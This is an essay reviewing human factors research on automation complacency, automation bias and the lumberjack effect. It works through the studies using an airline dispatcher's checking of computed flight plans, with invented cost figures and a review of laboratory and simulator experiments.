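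Bainbridge offered an argument rather than an experiment. Her process operators also typically looked after one plant, whereas a dispatcher has many flights. Her argument has lasted because it depends on how work is divided between people and automation, not on any particular machine. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to office work that AI agents do while a person monitors them.

### Use, misuse and disuse

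In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley examined why one person relies on a system that a colleague ignores, which Bainbridge's paper does not explain. They defined *use* as a person's choice to turn automation on or off, which depends on trust, workload, confidence in one's own ability and the risks involved. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it when it would help, often after too many false alarms. *Abuse* is automating a task without regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

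A dispatcher who accepts Providence as the alternate for Flight 482 without checking the coastal forecast is misusing the software. Silencing the fog alert after ten false warnings is disuse. An airline that doubles the number of flights per desk because the software now raises alerts may be abusing the automation, and its dispatchers will then have little choice but to misuse it.

Riley's experiments found both underuse and overuse of automation. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, reports that only 35% of students used an automated aid under normal conditions, rising to 50% under high workload. In a follow-on experiment, however, a third of the pilots kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing. Making dispatchers generally more suspicious of their software could therefore replace overuse with underuse. Parasuraman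 and Riley's terms do not define the right amount of reliance, which someone has to work out before calling any behaviour misuse.

### How uneventful experience reduces checking

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 model adds an explanation of how checking declines over time. A person starts with some tendency to rely on automation, and the system has a good record. Other tasks compete for attention, so the person looks at the automated task less often, or looks without taking in what is there. Because the automation is usually right, nothing goes wrong and the person saves some time, which strengthens the tendency to rely on the system. Noticing a failure weakens that tendency.

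People can stop checking reliable automation without being lazy or unusually trusting. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation in which a simple learning network reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the effect of returning control to the operator from time to time. The network has no attitudes, so learning from a long run of successes may be enough to cause the decline in checking.

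People can learn the same lesson without automation. Aerossurance's *Complacency* recounts a 2015 near miss involving railway track workers near Doncaster, England. They had walked back from a job without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could do so again after lunch.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, affects experts as well as novices, and does not disappear with simple practice. The paper also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and "cannot be prevented" by training or instructions, which is a strong conclusion to draw from the kinds of training researchers had tried by 2010. The finding about competing tasks applies well to dispatchers, who nearly always have another flight to plan. It fits poorly with Young and Stanton's theory that the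 danger comes from having too little to do, although a dispatcher could face both conditions on the same day.

The model allows for differences between people, but these are hard to measure. Gawron reviews an experiment with 40 undergraduates in which those who scored high on a scale of complacency potential monitored less well. Scores on the scale also correlated at 0.71 with those on a questionnaire about everyday mental slips, such as failing to notice road signs. The scale may therefore partly measure general absent-mindedness, and an airline would be unwise to use it to choose dispatchers.

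### A missed failure does not prove complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the most serious objection to this research. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time. The best strategy is to look more often at whatever changes quickly, fails often or matters most, and only occasionally at a source that is nearly always right. Someone who follows this strategy perfectly, or even checks more often than it requires, will still miss a failure that happens between two looks, so a missed failure does not by itself show complacency.

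If routine weather reports for Boston come out once an hour, a dispatcher who checks every five minutes learns little more than one who checks hourly, apart from the occasional special report. But the dispatcher who checks hourly may learn of a sudden closure 50 minutes late. Whether that dispatcher was complacent depends on how often they should have checked, given the other 19 flights in the air, not on the delay alone.

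The official definition raises the same difficulty. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron). An investigator who uses the term has to show that the assumption was already unjustified before anyone knew about the failure.

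Researchers therefore need to measure the checking itself, for example by recording which pages a dispatcher opens, when, and for how long. They must then compare the rate of checking with one they have justified in advance, based on how often the automation fails, how much time and attention a check takes, and how much harm a missed failure causes.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modeled a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks, one of them automated. It assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculated the best one. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this optimum. However, they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse. The result depends on the penalties the researchers assigned,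 but it suggests that some apparent complacency is people learning how to monitor.

Defenders of the concept of complacency have accepted much of the objection. Parasuraman and Manzey wanted evidence of both too little monitoring and a visible effect on performance before calling something complacency. They also pointed to experiments that recorded what people looked at, and to comparisons in which people doing the same tasks found more failures when the automation was less consistent. This reply is reasonable for laboratory work, where the experimenter knows the failure rate, but it helps less in dispatch, which has no agreed rate of checking.

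Moray and Inagaki also objected that the word "complacency" blames the operator for what may be poor design. Aerossurance prefers safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones's distinction between failing to perceive a risk and perceiving it but accepting it. Both could be called complacency, but they call for different remedies. A dispatcher who does not know that sea fog can close Boston and Providence together needs better information. One who knows this and accepts Providence anyway, to save fuel, may be responding to pressure from the airline.

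### What it costs to check every plan

Some invented numbers help in discussing what rate of checking is justified. Suppose one plan in 500 has a serious flaw, a full check takes 3 minutes, and a dispatcher handles 40 flights a shift. Checking every plan takes 120 minutes, more than a fifth of a nine-hour shift. The dispatcher meets an average of 40/500 = 0.08 flaws a shift, or one every 12.5 shifts, and so spends 25 hours checking for each flaw.

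That sounds like a poor use of time, but a serious flaw can be expensive. Let p be the chance that a plan is flawed, d the chance that a check finds the flaw, L the average loss that finding it prevents, and C the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

p × d × L > C.

If a dispatcher's time costs $100 an hour, a three-minute check costs $5. If one plan in 500 contains an error and a check catches 80% of errors, checking is worth the money once the average loss from an error exceeds $3,125. A single diversion can easily cost more than that, so a dispatcher with two free hours should check every plan.

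On a busy day, C is much higher because the dispatcher has to take the two hours from time spent on flights already in the air. It then makes sense to choose which flights to check. Suppose 8 of the 40 flights, those with fog, storms or late weight changes, account for three-quarters of the flaws.

| Plans checked | Time per shift | Shifts per flaw met | Checking time per flaw met |
|---|---|---|---|
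| All 40 | 120 minutes | 12.5 | 25 hours |
| The 8 riskier plans | 24 minutes | About 17 | Under 7 hours |
| The other 32 | 96 minutes | 50 | 80 hours |

A dispatcher who has 40 plans to review in a snowstorm can reasonably check the 8 riskier ones fully and only glance at the other 32, even if a flaw in one of those 32 gets through. Opening none of the 40 on a quiet day because the plans have always been fine is complacent. The difference will rarely show in the results, because if 1 in 500 plans is flawed, the chance that all 40 are sound is (499/500)^40, or about 92%.

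Selective checking depends on the dispatcher knowing where the risk lies. A frozen weather feed makes a flight to a foggy destination look like one of the 32 safe ones. Checking a few ordinary plans at random would give some protection.

Individual dispatchers also cannot learn the flaw rate from experience. If one plan in 500 is flawed, a dispatcher who carefully checks 500 plans still has a 37% chance of seeing no flaws. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500, a dispatcher would need to check about 1,500 plans and find no flaws, which would take more than 37 shifts of checking every plan. An airline could pool the results from all its desks and have a usable estimate within days.

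A dispatcher who checks nothing learns even more slowly. If they hear about the consequences of one missed flaw in 20, they get that feedback once every 250 shifts, which is more than a year's work. Meanwhile, not checking saves them two hours every shift. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, this is close to the worst possible balance of feedback.

### Two people reading the same plan

The captain's review should catch some of what the dispatcher misses. If the dispatcher finds a share d1 of flaws, the captain finds a share d2, and their misses are independent, the chance that a plan is flawed and gets past both is

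p(1 − d1)(1 − d2).

With p = 1/500, d1 = 0.8 and d2 = 0.7, this is 0.00012, or about one plan in 8,300. The dispatcher alone would let through one in 2,500.

A dispatcher and a captain are unlikely to miss flaws independently when both rely on the same computed plan. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 flawed plans contain a wrong weight or forecast that nobody could detect by reading the plan. The dispatcher still finds 800 of the 1,000, all from the 850 detectable ones, which leaves 50 for the captain to catch. Working alone, the captain finds 700 of the 1,000, or about 82% of the detectable ones. At that rate, the captain catches about 41 of the remaining 50, which is only about a fifth of the dispatcher's 200 misses. The two together miss 159 flawed plans (150 undetectable and 9 detectable), compared with 60 if their misses were independent.

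The correct formula replaces d2 with the captain's chance of finding a flaw *that the dispatcher has missed*, which in this example is about 0.2 rather than 0.7. An airline can raise that chance by giving the captain different evidence, such as the final weight direct from the load planners or a forecast from a second supplier. Asking the captain to read the same pages more carefully would catch at most 9 more of every 1,000 flawed plans.

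Sharing the job can also lower d1 and d2, each person's chance of catching a flaw. If each relies on the other and both chances fall to 0.5, they miss 250 of 1,000 flaws, more than one careful dispatcher would miss alone.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers believe that the more a system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Christopher Wickens called this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 18 experiments.

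Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment from less to more automated. Systems ranked higher if they handled later steps or had more autonomy. It then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (exactly the same).

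| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is fairly well supported. The drawback after a breakdown is less well supported, since only five of the nine experiments found one. The pooled results for workload and awareness only just reached, or just missed, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

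The most quoted conclusion is that the harm grows sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing the action. Across six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That average appears to come from only two of the six, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis, so it is weak evidence for a design rule. If the rule is right, dispatch software that proposes Providence as the alternate is riskier than software that only displays fog forecasts for Boston and Providence.

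Students were the participants in all but four of the experiments. Three used experts, including pilots and air traffic controllers, and none used dispatchers.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested how different amounts of automation affected licensed crews following realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. In an earlier reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make results from simple laboratory tasks a poor guide to a control room.

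Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a valve in the plant had failed, while the computer system guiding the crew had kept working. The study measured awareness by asking which readings were important, not what the readings were. It had only eight crews, possibly too few to reveal a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. The crews' ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

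These criticisms are strong enough to keep the nuclear study from refuting the lumberjack effect, but they do not confirm the effect, and Wickens and colleagues concede that its application to complex work remains an open question. Johnson (2025) nevertheless cites the meta-analysis as evidence of "clear trade-offs". Findings on partly automated cars are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found workload similar to manual driving and others did not, and that findings also differ on how much drivers look away from the road.

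For a dispatcher, the stuck valve is like fog closing Boston while the software works normally, and more automation could well help with that. A complete breakdown is like the planning system going down, when the dispatcher has to build a fuel plan by hand. Software that runs normally but proposes the wrong alternate is a third problem. The nuclear study did not include it. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, and the average effect on awareness was weak.

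## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and automated advice

An airline rarely knows how many bad flight plans its dispatchers miss, because it hears only about those that cause trouble. In a laboratory, the researcher decides when the automation will fail and can count how many participants notice. Most participants have been students, with smaller numbers of pilots and air traffic controllers. Studies of computer-suggested flight plans resemble dispatch work more closely but are a separate line of research.

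### Constant and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a PC. In the first experiment, participants kept a marker on a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

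Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at its high setting and 9 (56%) at its low setting. Some participants had the same setting throughout, while for others it switched every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant setting found about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with 82% for those whose setting kept switching.

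In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges. They detected failures very well, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. People could therefore read the gauges well, and probably missed failures in the first experiment because the manual tasks took their attention. This somewhat supports the Canadian arrangement in which one dispatcher plans flights and another watches them. But even at the high-reliability setting, the automated routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, far too many to test whether someone stays alert on a quiet night.

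May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the whole job by hand, so unreliable automation is not a remedy either. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 people who were not pilots on a similar simulation and again found more complacency when reliability was constant and high. Indramani Singh had also worked on the 1993 experiment with Parasuraman and Molloy, so this is not a fully independent replication.

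### Rarer failures

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied monitoring under conditions closer to those of real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and the researchers also tested whether they noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, which worsened as participants gained experience with the system. Participants were also worse at monitoring displays that took more thought to interpret.

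That last result matters for dispatch. A needle outside its normal range is easy to recognise, but a dispatcher can tell that the fuel on Flight 482 is wrong only by comparing it with the planned figure for that point on the route and allowing for the wind. If Bailey and Scerbo are right, monitoring declines most on checks like this.

The experiments come from Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, so the two works are one body of evidence. The dissertation also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored less well overall.

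### Air traffic controllers

In a 2001 experiment summarised in *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman had 14 working, certified controllers handle similar simulated traffic in two roles. In the active role, the controllers issued instructions to keep aircraft apart. In the passive role, the pilots were responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and the controllers only clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming.

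On average, controllers spotted a conflict 251 seconds ahead in the active role and 197 seconds ahead in the passive one. The whole difference came from busy traffic, where controllers spotted conflicts almost two minutes later in the passive role. They were no slower in moderate traffic.

The role did not significantly affect how many conflicts controllers missed, but the amount of traffic did. They missed about 15% with an average of 11 aircraft and 65% with 17. The second figure does not transfer directly to a dispatcher with 15 to 20 flights in the air, because a controller's task grows faster with traffic. A controller looks for conflicts between pairs of aircraft, and 11 aircraft make 55 pairs while 17 make 136, about two and a half times as many. A dispatcher can mostly judge each flight separately, so going from 11 to 17 flights increases the work by about half. The controllers were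 also unused to airspace in which aircraft choose their own routes.

The controllers in this experiment had no automation to trust, so it shows the effect of being out of the loop rather than complacency. It suggests that on a busy day, a Canadian Type C flight follower, who only passes on information, might take longer to notice trouble than a dispatcher who makes decisions about the flight. That is an extrapolation, since Metzger and Parasuraman varied what the controllers did, not only their legal authority.

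Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a decision aid that pointed out conflicts. When it worked, they performed better and found the work less demanding. When it was inaccurate, they were less likely to detect one conflict than when they worked without it. Parasuraman's 2010 review with Dietrich Manzey adds that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often when they had the aid. A single conflict is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the eye-movement data partly address Moray and Inagaki's objection because they show a change in the checking itself.

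### Highlighting what needs attention

Two 2025 experiments from the University of Western Australia tested automation more like the exception lists that airlines use. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) trained 204 students to control simulated air traffic, with about eight aircraft on screen at once. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close to each other. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

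Each version of the software dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts over an hour and a half and missed the same six. Students with the highlighting resolved those six faster. The lumberjack effect predicts this, since these students were still doing more of the work themselves.

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, used a similar task with 192 participants but made the automation fail only once. They compared three groups with people who had only the software that resolved conflicts itself:

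| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with self-resolving software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Both | Self-resolving software only | 8 points lower |

When the highlighting still worked, people also noticed the other software's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. The 8-point improvement is small, about four people if the four groups were equal in size, but the 42-point increase is much harder to dismiss. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to decide where to look.

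The two experiments seem to conflict on which kind of automation is safer when it fails, although they share researchers. One possible reason is that Griffiths and colleagues' result concerns response times, and an average leaves out anyone who never responds. Another is that their student participants learned from six failures in 90 minutes that the highlighting was incomplete, while Bowden and colleagues' participants had no chance to learn this.

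Dispatchers using exception software are more like the second group, since they seldom see the list fail. The list is also a form of highlighting. If the list and the planning software draw on the same frozen weather feed, both fail together, and the dispatcher loses the benefit of having two systems.

### Following wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. All the students had gauges that were always correct, so those with the computer could check all its output.

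Students with a computer responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Psychologists call missing an unannounced event an *omission error*. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, which students with the computer did about 65% of the time when its recommendation contradicted the gauges.

These figures do not mean that people are generally better off without an aid. Suppose people respond to everything the computer announces and to 59% of what it leaves out. If it leaves out a share m of events, they miss 0.41m overall. People working alone missed 3%, so the computer helps only if

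0.41m < 0.03,

which means that it must leave out fewer than about 7% of events. A dispatcher with 20 flights in the air would not catch anything like 97% of problems unaided. If the unaided figure were 70%, the computer would help as long as it left out fewer than 73%. Alerts can therefore be well worth having even though dispatchers miss many of the problems that the alerts leave out.

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they missed about 55% of the automation failures that could lead to omission errors. The pilots who received a false engine-fire message, unsupported by the other instruments, shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. Many remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

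An unnecessary engine shutdown is a weaker example of bias than it seems. Ignoring a real fire could be fatal, while a twin-engined aircraft can fly on one engine, so a pilot may reasonably act before checking everything. That reasoning does not excuse a dispatcher who accepts Providence without checking an hour before departure. The false memories are more troubling, because they suggest that an airline should not rely on a dispatcher's honest recollection of having checked the coastal forecasts.

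### Does a second person help?

The students with the computer missed 41% of unannounced events. If two people each missed events at that rate, and did so independently, both would miss only about 17% of them (0.41 × 0.41). In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared students working in pairs with students working alone. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automation did not announce and to follow its wrong advice.

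Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the test with professional flight crews in 2001. The bias and the false memories of an engine fire both persisted. A second trained person looking at the same instruments therefore added much less protection than if the two people's errors had been independent.

A dispatcher and captain differ from the pairs in these experiments because they work in different places and usually read the plan at different times. This separation might improve checking, since neither sees the other accept the plan, but it might also make the captain's check weaker, because a qualified person has already signed the plan. The experiments do not separate these effects, but they make it harder to assume that a second signature means a second check, which weakens the strongest claims about joint responsibility.

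### Explanations and stated confidence

Explaining automated advice may help people notice when the reasoning is wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) tested this with about 190 participants, who chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from a computer that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Some participants saw more of the computer's reasoning than others.

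Participants who saw more of the computer's reasoning accepted 94% of its good advice, compared with 88% for those who saw less. Overall, they were no better at rejecting bad advice. Among those who saw more of the reasoning, people with the more reliable computer were somewhat worse at rejecting its mistakes than people with the less reliable one.

This could happen in dispatch. The software might accurately explain that it chose Providence because the airport is 50 miles from Boston, has an acceptable forecast and requires less fuel than Albany. The explanation makes the advice look better supported but leaves out the fog. It would help more if it listed what the software had not checked.

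Displaying an aid's confidence produced better results, although in an older experiment. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots with a decision aid for ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was in general, while the other half also saw its confidence change from case to case. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. Those who saw the aid's confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed a first response that was not working.

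A confidence estimate for each piece of advice can show people when to be suspicious, which a general warning cannot do. This works only if the software can detect when it may be wrong. Most flight planning systems treat one wind forecast as certain, so they have no useful confidence estimate to display for the wind. Software with a frozen weather feed might also show high confidence in the last good forecast for Boston. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) listed confidence estimates among the features that automated systems could offer, along with comparisons between separate sources of data. Such comparisons would be more likely than confidence estimates to catch a frozen feed.

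### Trust, workload and experience

Findings conflict on whether people miss more failures when they trust automation more. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring worsened as trust rose. In the newer Australian experiment, however, Griffiths and colleagues found that students resolved more of the conflicts the software missed when they trusted it more than they usually did. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with the software that resolved conflicts itself, a rise in trust made people slower.

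These results may contradict each other less than they appear to. A person can trust automation more than other people do and monitor it badly, yet monitor best when their own trust is highest. The students rated their trust every three minutes, and those who felt they were doing well may have partly credited the software. Still, the group tried to replicate its earlier finding about trust and failed. An airline that tried to predict lapses by asking dispatchers how much they trusted the software would be relying on a very unstable relationship between trust and monitoring.

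The earlier Australian experiment found no effect of workload, but in the 2025 one, students resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average. Fatigue also made them miss more in 2025, whereas in the earlier experiment a rise in fatigue had made the less tired participants faster. The 2025 workload results fit better with the 1993 finding that competing tasks cause people to miss failures, and they are more plausible for a dispatcher working through a snowstorm.

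Monitoring got worse with experience in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments. In the sampling analysis mentioned earlier, however, people with reliable automation came closer over time to the best way of dividing their attention. Both findings could be true, since someone who checks efficiently can still miss a rare failure.

The evidence on personality is also hard to interpret. In the complacency-scale experiment that Gawron reviews, the high scorers who monitored the automation less well were also worse at the manual tracking task. If they had left the automation alone to concentrate on other work, their tracking should have been at least as good as anyone else's. They also scored as more prone to boredom. The scale may identify people who found the whole session tedious or who were worse at this kind of task.

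### How far the results apply to dispatch

The direction of the main results probably applies to dispatch, but the percentages do not. The controllers and pilots made errors similar to the students', so dispatchers are unlikely to be immune. How often a dispatcher would miss a failure depends on several differences between the laboratory and the control centre, some of which would make misses more likely and others less likely.

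Failure rates differ most. The last row of the table uses the earlier example's invented rate of one serious flaw in 500 plans, with 40 plans in a nine-hour shift.

| Setting | Failures | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, low reliability | 7 in 10 minutes | Under 90 seconds |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, high reliability | 2 in 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 6 in 90 minutes | 15 minutes |
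| Dispatch example | 0.08 a shift | 12.5 shifts |

Even the Australian students faced failures about 450 times as often as this dispatcher would. People tend to catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer, so the laboratory figures probably overstate how well dispatchers catch them.

Researchers often use frequent failures because a single failure yields little data, since each participant either catches it or misses it. To reliably distinguish a 50% miss rate from a 30% miss rate, a researcher would need about 90 people in each group. That is feasible with students but very expensive with controllers or dispatchers, whose employers would have to release them from work. Experiments on professionals therefore tend either to have few participants or to make the automation fail more often than it would in real operations.

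Participants in laboratory experiments have also practised finding the kind of failure they are tested on, whereas a dispatcher may face a fault that no training course has described. The National Research Council gives a similar example from air traffic control, in which a construction worker with a digger cut the power to New York's approach control centre. Nobody calculating the system's reliability would have predicted this. Detection should therefore be worse in dispatch than in the laboratory, at least for unusual failures.

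In most experiments, the automation fails on cases that are no harder than the rest. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), which tested advice on steering one ship clear of another, made the advice wrong more often when the choice was difficult. This is more realistic, since software that proposes alternate airports is more likely to go wrong in coastal fog than on a clear day. Dispatchers will find the same cases difficult, which lowers their chance of catching the error. But experienced dispatchers know which cases are difficult and can check them more carefully, so the net effect is uncertain.

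Dispatchers usually have longer to catch an error than participants watching gauges, who have seconds to respond, or controllers, who have a few minutes. A dispatcher who overlooks a wrong weight at 11 a.m. may notice it at 11:40, or hear about it from the captain or a load planner before the aircraft leaves. An experiment that stopped at the first look would count this as a miss. Laboratory experiments therefore probably overstate how often planning errors go uncaught, but dispatchers have much less time to reconsider when a destination closes late in the flight.

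Laboratory sessions are short compared with a working life. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), an air traffic control simulation, the phase with malfunctioning automation lasted eight minutes. Participants in such experiments are still learning the software and have not had years in which nothing went wrong. More exposure probably reduces routine checking further. It also teaches dispatchers roughly how much fuel a flight from Denver to Boston should burn, which students cannot learn in an afternoon. That knowledge may let dispatchers spot a large error at a glance.

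The students had less at stake than dispatchers do. Griffiths and colleagues paid a bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars for good performance, whereas a US dispatcher who misses an error could lose a certificate, and people could die. Higher stakes should encourage more checking. Professionals have made similar errors in simulators, but no lives were at risk there either, so those experiments do not settle how much the stakes matter. Dispatchers also have reasons to check less than students would, since every minute spent checking a sound plan delays another flight, and no researcher is recording what they miss.

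## Experiments with computer-suggested flight plans

Participants who monitored gauges could usually check the automation against correct instruments. A dispatcher judging a route around a storm has no such reference, because a route can be legal and cheap but still unwise. The experiments closest to dispatchers' work date from the early 1990s, when a group led from Ohio State University had airline pilots, and later dispatchers, reroute flights around thunderstorms. Some versions of the group's software proposed the new route.

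### Three versions of the same software

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots on the Flight Planning Test Bed, a research system that ran on a Macintosh with two screens. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, the airways and the current weather or the forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the legs of a route with their altitudes, turbulence and fuel. Pilots could keep up to four routes and compare their flight times and the fuel left at the destination.

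Ten pilots used each version:

- **Sketching.** The pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set a maximum level of turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic.** The computer displayed a route with no forecast turbulence or precipitation as soon as the case began. The pilot still had the tools from the other two versions.

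All the pilots could see the same weather. The researchers told those in the automatic group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own, so a pilot who accepted a poor suggestion had the information and permission to reject it.

The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Training took about half of the three-hour session, which left at most about 20 minutes for each of the four cases. The dispatchers observed by Huang and colleagues typically had much less time.

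The table shows how many pilots out of ten chose the computer's route (in Cases 2 and 4, any route on the same side of the storm) and how many worked out routes in more than one direction.

| Case | Computer's route | Chose it: sketching / on request / automatic | Explored more than one direction: sketching / on request / automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, reasonable | 2 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
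| 2 | North, the most efficient | 6 / 9 / 10 | 8 / 5 / 4 |
| 3 | East, poor | 1 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 / 9 |
| 4 | North, slightly shorter but riskier | 5 / 5 / 7 | 6 / 5 / 9 |

### Looking closely at a route

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. Two of the ten sketchers matched the computer's route, compared with nine pilots in each of the other groups. The sketchers never saw that route and had many others to choose from, so this difference is less informative than the fact that six of them went further north than the computer proposed, leaving more room in case the storm moved.

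Layton and colleagues traced this to a single decision. North of the storm, pilots sketching their own routes had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing along a more northerly airway. To pick the next point, they zoomed in and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm, which prompted some to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots with access to computed routes, 18 looked at the suggestion on the national map, often without displaying the airways, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it.

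All of these routes were reasonable, so accepting the suggestion in Case 1 did no harm. The researchers had predicted that pilots given a suggestion would think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that the prediction applied to this case. They admitted making the same kind of oversight as the pilots.

Something similar could happen with Flight 482. A dispatcher who looks for an alternate by checking the airports near Boston one at a time has some reason to ask what could close each of them, but if the computer has already suggested Providence, the dispatcher only has to confirm that its forecast is acceptable.

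### The cost of planning unaided

Sketching had its own disadvantages. In Case 2, on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the storm to the south looked smaller than the one to the north, but the southern route had strong headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers chose the southern route, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind display. The computer included the wind in its calculations automatically.

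If the designs had no effect, the chance of so large a difference between the three groups would be about 4% by Layton and colleagues' test, or about 9% by an exact calculation, which suits such small groups better. However, the researchers had expected the sketchers in particular to do worse here, and comparing them with the other 20 pilots gives about 3%. The result is reasonably good evidence that people miss efficient routes when they have to find them by hand.

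The worst example came in Case 3, where one sketcher planned a route around the eastern side of a storm system that used 24% more fuel than a sensible western route. If a detour added 24% to the 18,000 pounds of fuel that Flight 482 needs to reach Boston, the flight would burn an extra 4,320 pounds, more than its entire 45-minute reserve. Two other sketchers each made six attempts at a route in that case, and a dispatcher with 20 flights in the air could not spend that long on one.

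### A poor suggestion

The flight in Case 3 had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered across its path, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer first suggested an eastern route that ran between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one.

Layton and colleagues chose this case because the computer's suggestion was poor. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it rated a narrow gap between two storms as no worse than open sky. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have joined. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, the computer proposed a better route to the west, but pilots in the automatic group saw the eastern route through the gap first.

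One sketcher, three pilots in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route, which the researchers considered poor. Smith and McCoy (1991) note in their progress report, *Enroute Flight Planning*, that the four pilots in the automatic group also concluded afterwards that it was a very poor choice.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA manuscript by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, states that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is right, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design had no effect and five of the 20 pilots in these two groups would have chosen the eastern route anyway, chance would split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. A test across all three groups also gives about 30%.

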